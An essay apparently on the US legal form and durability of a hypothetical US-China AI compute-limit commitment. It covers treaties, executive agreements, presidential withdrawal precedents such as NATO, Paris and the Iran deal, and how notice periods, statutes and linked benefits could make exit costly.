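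Presidents' use of political commitments is weaker evidence than it seems that they are avoiding the Senate's two-thirds vote, because most binding American agreements are executive agreements, which do not need that vote either. If presidents are replacing executive agreements with political texts, they must have another reason, perhaps speed, secrecy or the wish to keep their options open. Until 2023, the general duty to report agreements to Congress also did not cover non-binding texts. Other governments make many non-binding agreements too, even where parliament approves treaties by a simple majority.

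#### Hardening moves into domestic law

A second view is that political commitments can still become binding under the rule, but through domestic law rather than treaties. The Missile Technology Control Regime and the Wassenaar Arrangement seem to support this. In both cases, governments' commitments to each other stayed political, while American companies faced penalties under US law.

The Senate's two-thirds rule probably does not explain why the Missile Technology Control Regime relies on a political text and domestic law. All seven founders chose a political text, and only the United States would have needed a two-thirds Senate vote for a treaty. A treaty would still have required domestic law, as the Chemical Weapons Convention did, because officials would have needed power to refuse licences and punish exporters. Most international promises about companies need domestic law anyway,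 though the two-thirds rule may affect whether a treaty accompanies it.

A president who could not get a treaty could ask Congress to put the AI commitment into a statute, but the other government would have no legal claim if Congress later repealed it.

#### Political will matters more

The remaining view is that the Senate matters less than whether a president wants a binding promise. Once Bush accepted a treaty on warheads, the Senate approved it easily. Trump, by contrast, has repeatedly opposed stronger rules on AI. In September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, The Straits Times reported. A Euronews headline in November read *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

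China's intentions are uncertain too. Fudan University's review reports that some American critics think China uses AI talks to gain time to catch up. If they are right, China might welcome a dialogue but resist inspections, and even a president with 67 Senate votes would still need China's agreement.

When the US doesn't seek a strict agreement, it is hard to tell whether the cause is a lack of political will or the Senate's rules. A president who expects to lose a Senate vote may never ask for such an agreement, and from outside that looks the same as not wanting one. Officials may also say they prefer a soft promise when they have already given up on a harder one.

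The incident channel helps distinguish the two explanations because the president probably doesn't need the Senate to make it binding. If the two-thirds rule were the main obstacle, the governments should at least have a binding agreement on warnings by now. They have not even published a definition of an incident. Votes in Congress matter much more for suspension, but the votes needed to pass a law matter before the two-thirds Senate majority needed for a treaty.

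## Keeping the commitment when the presidency changes

A new president taking office on 20 January 2029 would have some way to leave the AI commitment if it were in force, whatever its form. The form affects how long withdrawal takes and whether anyone in the United States could stop it.

### How each form ends

A president can end a political commitment with an announcement, while an executive agreement normally ends under its own terms, usually after a period of notice.

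If an AI commitment has no exit clause, the Vienna Convention makes it harder to leave lawfully, possibly harder than the negotiators intended. Article 54 allows a country to leave if all the parties consent. Without that consent, Article 56 rules out withdrawal unless the parties meant to permit it or the nature of the agreement implies a right to leave, and even then it requires twelve months' notice.

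Article 62 allows withdrawal after a fundamental change of circumstances that the parties did not foresee. Finke thinks a country outside an AI agreement might cause such a change if it gained a realistic chance of building more advanced systems than the members. Rapid progress in AI would be a weaker excuse for leaving the commitment, because the commitment's trigger shows that the governments foresaw such progress.

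Congress can set the exit terms of a congressional-executive agreement. In Mulligan's example, the United States joined the World Health Organization under a 1948 law that reserves the right to leave on one year's notice. President Trump gave notice in 2020, and President Biden cancelled it on his first day in office. Trump gave notice again in January 2025, and the United States left a year later. The notice period preserved American membership only the first time, when a presidential election fell within it.

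### Who can end a treaty

The Constitution sets out a procedure for making treaties but none for ending them. In the nineteenth century, presidents usually ended treaties together with Congress. In 1846, after Congress called for an end to a treaty with Britain on the Oregon Territory, Secretary of State James Buchanan told the American envoy that both the envoy and the president had a duty to conform. President McKinley ended parts of a trade treaty with Switzerland without Congress in 1899, and acting without Congress became the normal practice during the twentieth century.

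Supporters of a president's power to end a treaty alone compare it to dismissing a senior official, whom the president can generally remove alone even though the Senate had to consent to the appointment. Opponents compare treaties to statutes, which a president cannot repeal, because the Constitution makes both the supreme law of the land. Neither comparison is exact. For example, Congress can pass a statute over a president's veto, but nobody can make a treaty without the president.

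The Supreme Court had a chance to settle the question in Goldwater v. Carter (1979). President Carter had recognised the government in Beijing and given the required year's notice to end a defence treaty with Taiwan. Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued. The Court ordered the case dismissed, but no single explanation had the support of a majority:

- Four justices called it a political question for the president and Congress to resolve.
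- Justice Powell thought it was too early for a court to act, because the Senate had not formally opposed Carter's decision.
- Justice Brennan would have ruled for Carter, but only because the president has the power to recognise foreign governments.

Lower courts later relied on the view of the four justices to dismiss challenges to treaty withdrawals by Presidents Reagan and George W. Bush.

Most specialists now accept that a president may withdraw from a treaty without Congress's approval if the treaty or international law permits it and Congress has not forbidden it. Congress had required 120 days' warning before the United States gave notice of leaving the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed unarmed observation flights over its members' territory. In 2020, the Trump administration notified Congress and the other members of the withdrawal on the same day. The Justice Department defended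 this by claiming that only the president can decide to withdraw from a treaty, and that Congress cannot even impose a waiting period.

### The NATO withdrawal law

Congress took the opposite position in December 2023, in a law sponsored by Senators Tim Kaine and Marco Rubio. Under the U.S. Code, the president may not "suspend, terminate, denounce, or withdraw" from the North Atlantic Treaty without the approval of two-thirds of the senators present or an Act of Congress. The law also bars officials from spending money on a withdrawal without that approval and requires the president to notify two congressional committees at least 180 days before acting. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Separation of Powers and NATO Withdrawal* (2026), it appears to be the first statute to prohibit a president from unilaterally withdrawing from a treaty.

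If a president disobeyed the law, a court would be more likely to hear the case than in 1979. In 2012 the Supreme Court held that judges can decide whether a statute unconstitutionally interferes with a president's power. The law would also largely resolve Powell's objection, since Congress has now taken a position. Under Justice Jackson's test, the president could win only by showing that the power to withdraw is his alone. Presidents have accepted some control by Congress. In 1986, for example, Reagan ended an air services agreement with South Africa after Congress overrode his veto of a law ordering him to do so.

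It would be harder to find someone who can show the injury needed to sue. The Congressional Research Service reports that judges have often found that members of Congress cannot show one.

No president has yet tested the law. In April 2026, Trump said he was "absolutely" considering leaving NATO, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *NATO Is Marking Its Seventy-Seventh Anniversary. Will It Be Its Last?* (2026). In September, two House members, one from each party, proposed a bill to restrict withdrawal further. It would end any withdrawal action after 30 days unless Congress approved it, according to Raufoglu's *As Russia Tests Western Alliance, US Lawmakers Push ‘NATO Shield’ Bill* (2026).

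Congress could copy the 2023 law for the AI commitment, and should keep the word "suspend". Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023 without withdrawing. A president might likewise stop sending warnings and refuse inspectors while claiming to remain in the agreement.

A public notice requirement might also make a lawsuit easier. The NATO law requires notice only to committees. If an AI law required the administration to publish its reasons 180 days before withdrawing, a news organisation could sue to obtain them, as Lawfare did over unpublished agreements. Winning the lawsuit would not keep the United States in the agreement, though.

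### The Iran nuclear deal

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran shows how quickly a president can abandon a detailed political commitment. Iran accepted limits on its uranium enrichment and wider access for international inspectors, and in return the United States, the European Union and the UN Security Council lifted many sanctions. The State Department told Congress that the deal was neither a treaty nor an executive agreement, and that nobody had signed it. As Mulligan notes, the law professor Julian Ku argued in September 2015 that the next president could end it on "Day One".

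Trump waited until 8 May 2018 to leave the Iran nuclear deal. US sanctions laws had stayed in force during the deal, and the government had kept its promise by repeatedly waiving them. Trump could therefore restore the sanctions without asking Congress or the other governments. His administration gave companies 90 or 180 days to end their business with Iran. International inspectors had reported that Iran was keeping to the deal's main limits. In July 2019, Iran began openly exceeding them.

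The "snapback" lasted much longer. It was a procedure for restoring UN sanctions, and the Security Council made it legally effective in a resolution of July 2015:

1. A participant in the deal would notify the Council that another participant had seriously failed to perform.
2. The Council would have 30 days to adopt a resolution keeping the sanctions lifted.
3. If it did not, the old sanctions would return.

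The sanctions relief would continue only if the Council passed the resolution in the second step. A permanent member could veto that resolution, so a single government could bring the sanctions back.

The United States tried to use the snapback in August 2020, arguing that the 2015 resolution still named it as a participant. Thirteen of the Council's 15 members rejected this because the United States had left the deal. Britain, France and Germany used the same procedure on 28 August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later. Russia and China refused to recognise the result.

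The deal therefore combined a political promise that one president could drop with a conditional obligation that other governments could activate ten years later. The AI commitment would be more fragile because it has only two parties, and if one left, nobody would remain to operate a similar procedure. With more members, those who stayed could keep exchanging warnings and jointly restrict chip sales to a country that resumed training above the limit.

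### The Paris Agreement

The Paris Agreement is binding, but presidents have moved the United States in and out of it without a vote in Congress.

| Step | Formal notice | Took effect |
|---|---|---|
| Joined under Obama | 3 September 2016 | 4 November 2016 |
| Left under Trump | 4 November 2019 | 4 November 2020 |
| Rejoined under Biden | 20 January 2021 | 19 February 2021 |
| Left under Trump | 27 January 2025 | 27 January 2026 |

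A country cannot give notice of leaving the Paris Agreement until three years after the agreement enters into force for it, and the withdrawal takes effect no sooner than a year after that notice. Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave, but these rules kept it in the agreement until the day after the 2020 election. It rejoined 107 days later.

The delay kept the United States in the agreement but did not protect its climate policy. On the day of his announcement, Trump said the country would stop carrying out the agreement. He could abandon the US emissions target immediately because the negotiators had left it non-binding. A long notice period would give duty (c) of the AI commitment equally little protection if the suspension clause used "should".

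The second exit was faster because the United States had rejoined almost four years earlier, so the three-year wait had already passed. Trump announced the decision on his first day in office and sent the notice a week later. Schonhardt's *So long, Paris* (2026) reported that the United States is the only country to have left twice. House Democrats pressed for a return at the annual UN climate conference in November 2026 but did not change the American position, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026).

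### The January 2026 withdrawals

On 7 January 2026, Trump ordered the government to withdraw from 66 international bodies, 31 of them connected to the United Nations. The list, published in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), ranges from an advisory committee on cotton to the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, which underlies the Paris Agreement. The order defined withdrawal from UN bodies as ending participation or funding as far as the law permits. The government gave formal notice of withdrawal from the climate convention on 27 February, and the United Nations (2026) recorded that the exit will take effect one year later.

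The Senate had approved the convention unanimously in 1992. Lawfare notes that Trump did not consult the Senate before leaving, and that no other country had ever left. Unanimous approval evidently gave the treaty no legal protection beyond its exit clause. But most of the 66 bodies did not depend on a Senate-approved treaty, so the order does not show that presidents treat treaties and other commitments alike. Verfassungsblog's *Retreating from Internationalism* (2026) adds that the practical effect is hard to measure, because the administration had already stopped taking part in the work of some of these bodies.

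Returning to the convention could be harder than leaving it. Just Security published an argument that the Senate's 1992 approval still stands, so a future president could rejoin without another vote. Scientific American reports that other legal experts think the approval may not last indefinitely. If they are right, a president would need 67 Senate votes to return. This would also affect the Paris Agreement, since only members of the convention can join it.

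The same problem could arise if negotiators made the AI commitment under an earlier treaty, because a later president could leave that treaty and weaken or remove the legal basis of both the treaty and the commitment.

### Whether treaties last longer

If one letter can end a treaty, does winning 67 Senate votes make a commitment last longer? In *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, Nyarko studied 7,966 American agreements concluded between 1982 and 2012. He used the State Department's annual list of agreements in force and counted an agreement as ended when it disappeared from the list.

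His method, survival analysis, comes from medical research. It estimates how long patients live after a treatment, even though some are still alive when the study ends. For agreements, the estimate works year by year. If a share $h_k$ of the agreements still in force ends in year $k$, the probability that an agreement lasts more than $t$ years is

$$S(t) = (1-h_1)(1-h_2)\cdots(1-h_t)$$

Small yearly differences add up. If 2 percent of one group and 1 percent of another ended each year, about 67 percent of the first and 82 percent of the second would remain after 20 years. These percentages are invented to show the method.

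Nyarko found that treaties lasted longer than comparable congressional-executive agreements, even after he accounted for factors such as which president made the agreement. Hathaway had suggested the reverse in *Treaties' End*. She expected presidents to find congressional-executive agreements harder to leave because those agreements rest on a law passed by Congress.

The result calls for some caution. Koremenos (2019) points out that Nyarko uses how long an agreement lasts as a proxy for its durability. An agreement may end early because the parties finished the job or replaced it with a better one, and an old treaty may stay on the list even though nobody obeys it. Nyarko's data also stop in 2012, before Trump's withdrawals.

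#### Treaties as signals

The political scientist Lisa Martin offered an explanation in 2005 for why treaties might be more reliable. A foreign government cannot directly observe whether a president intends to keep a promise. Getting a treaty through the Senate takes time and political favours, so a president who expects the promise to be short-lived has less reason to seek one. The foreign government can therefore take the choice of a treaty as a sign that the president intends to keep the promise.

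The argument can be put simply. Let $c$ be the political cost of the Senate process, $V_R$ the value of being trusted to a president who means to keep the promise, and $V_U$ its value to one who does not. The signal works if

$$V_U < c < V_R$$

If a treaty is too easy to obtain, both kinds of president will seek one, and if it is too hard, neither will. Martin also noted that allies have sometimes asked the United States to turn long-standing executive agreements into treaties for this reason.

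Nyarko's result may reflect presidents choosing treaties for promises they already expect the country to keep. A tax or extradition treaty with a close ally might have lasted just as long if it had been an executive agreement. Nyarko could account for recorded differences between agreements but not for a president's private expectations.

This objection does less damage to Martin's argument, which assumes that reliable presidents choose treaties. The other government could still learn something from an American decision to seek one. The objection matters more to senators who hope that insisting on a treaty will make an unwilling president keep the AI commitment. Choosing a treaty may signal that the president who signs it is committed, but it may not create any commitment in a later president, under whom duty (c) might apply.

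### Making exit costly for a conditional duty

A conditional duty requires little before it is triggered, so a president may not consider withdrawing until a company crosses the threshold. The exit rules therefore need to cover the months just after that.

#### Notice periods

Suppose the two governments sign the AI commitment on 10 January 2027, with a six-month suspension under duty (c). A new president takes office on 20 January 2029. On 1 March an audit finds that a company has crossed the threshold. The suspension begins on 15 March and should last until 15 September. The president might give notice on inauguration day or wait until the suspension starts.

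| Notice period | Notice given 20 January 2029 | Notice given 15 March 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | Duty ends 20 May 2029, after 66 days of suspension | Duty ends 15 July 2029, after 122 days |
| 180 days | Duty ends 19 July 2029, after 126 days | Duty ends 11 September 2029, four days early |
| 12 months | Duty ends 20 January 2030, after the full suspension | Duty ends 15 March 2030, after the full suspension |

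If a president gives notice $s$ months before the trigger, and the danger could arrive up to $D$ months after it, the notice period $N$ must satisfy

$$N > s + D$$

Nobody knows $D$, but it could be short, given how quickly the AI companies' own automation figures rose during 2026. A twelve-month notice period would probably bind a president who waited for the trigger before giving notice, but it would no longer bind one who gave notice a year before the trigger.

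Negotiators could narrow this gap with a minimum term like the one in the Paris Agreement. If neither government could give notice of withdrawal for three years, the earliest notice date would be 10 January 2030. With a twelve-month notice period, the earliest exit would be 10 January 2031, so the United States would remain bound for almost the first two years of the new president's term.

They could also forbid withdrawal during a suspension. Finke describes a similar rule in the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, under which a country that gives notice of withdrawal during an armed conflict remains bound until the conflict ends. No nuclear-armed state has joined that treaty, so it is a precedent for the wording more than for acceptance by major powers.

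The AI commitment should also provide that a party that suspends or cancels its withdrawal notice must give the full notice again if it later decides to leave. In 1993 North Korea gave the three months' notice required to leave the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, then suspended it one day before it took effect. When North Korea announced its withdrawal again in 2003, it claimed that it had only one day of notice left.

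The main argument against a long notice period is that an outsider could overtake a government that was still bound. Finke proposes four months for this reason, which is shorter than most of the notice periods in a sample of 86 agreements. He would omit the withdrawal clause altogether if no outsider could realistically catch up. Negotiators could keep long notice and still address this risk by requiring twelve months for ordinary withdrawal and a shorter period if inspectors confirmed that an outsider was training above the limit.

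#### Laws that outlive the agreement

A notice period works only if the government leaving the agreement respects it. Domestic law can protect a commitment independently of the agreement. If a president took the United States out of the Kigali Amendment, for example, the 2020 law on refrigerants would stay in force until Congress changed it.

Congress could protect duty (c) by putting the compute limit and the suspension into a statute. It would have to avoid making the companies' duties apply only "while the agreement is in force", because the president could then end them by withdrawing. Under the Iran deal, by contrast, the president could break the promise by letting the existing sanctions laws apply again.

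American companies would object that such a law could stop their training even after foreign competitors were free to continue. Congress could address this by having the domestic duty end if an American official certified, with evidence, that the other country had stopped complying. A president who opposed the law might still refuse to enforce it or delay the finding that starts a suspension, though the automatic deadline suggested earlier for the secretary of commerce would make delay harder.

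#### Linked benefits

The agreement could also provide benefits that companies and officials would lose if either country withdrew. The two governments might accept each other's safety tests, guarantee access to certain chips, or share information about attacks on AI systems, and end these benefits on the day either gave notice. A company that sold its models in both countries would then have a reason to oppose withdrawal, as would officials, who would lose their inspectors in the other country.

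Negotiators would need to stop each government from collecting its benefits early and leaving just before its duties began. Regular benefits, such as annual licences for chips, would be safer than a single large payment at signature. The people deciding whether to leave would also have to value the benefits more than a head start in AI. A president who thought that one more training run would give the United States a decisive lead might give up every benefit in the agreement.
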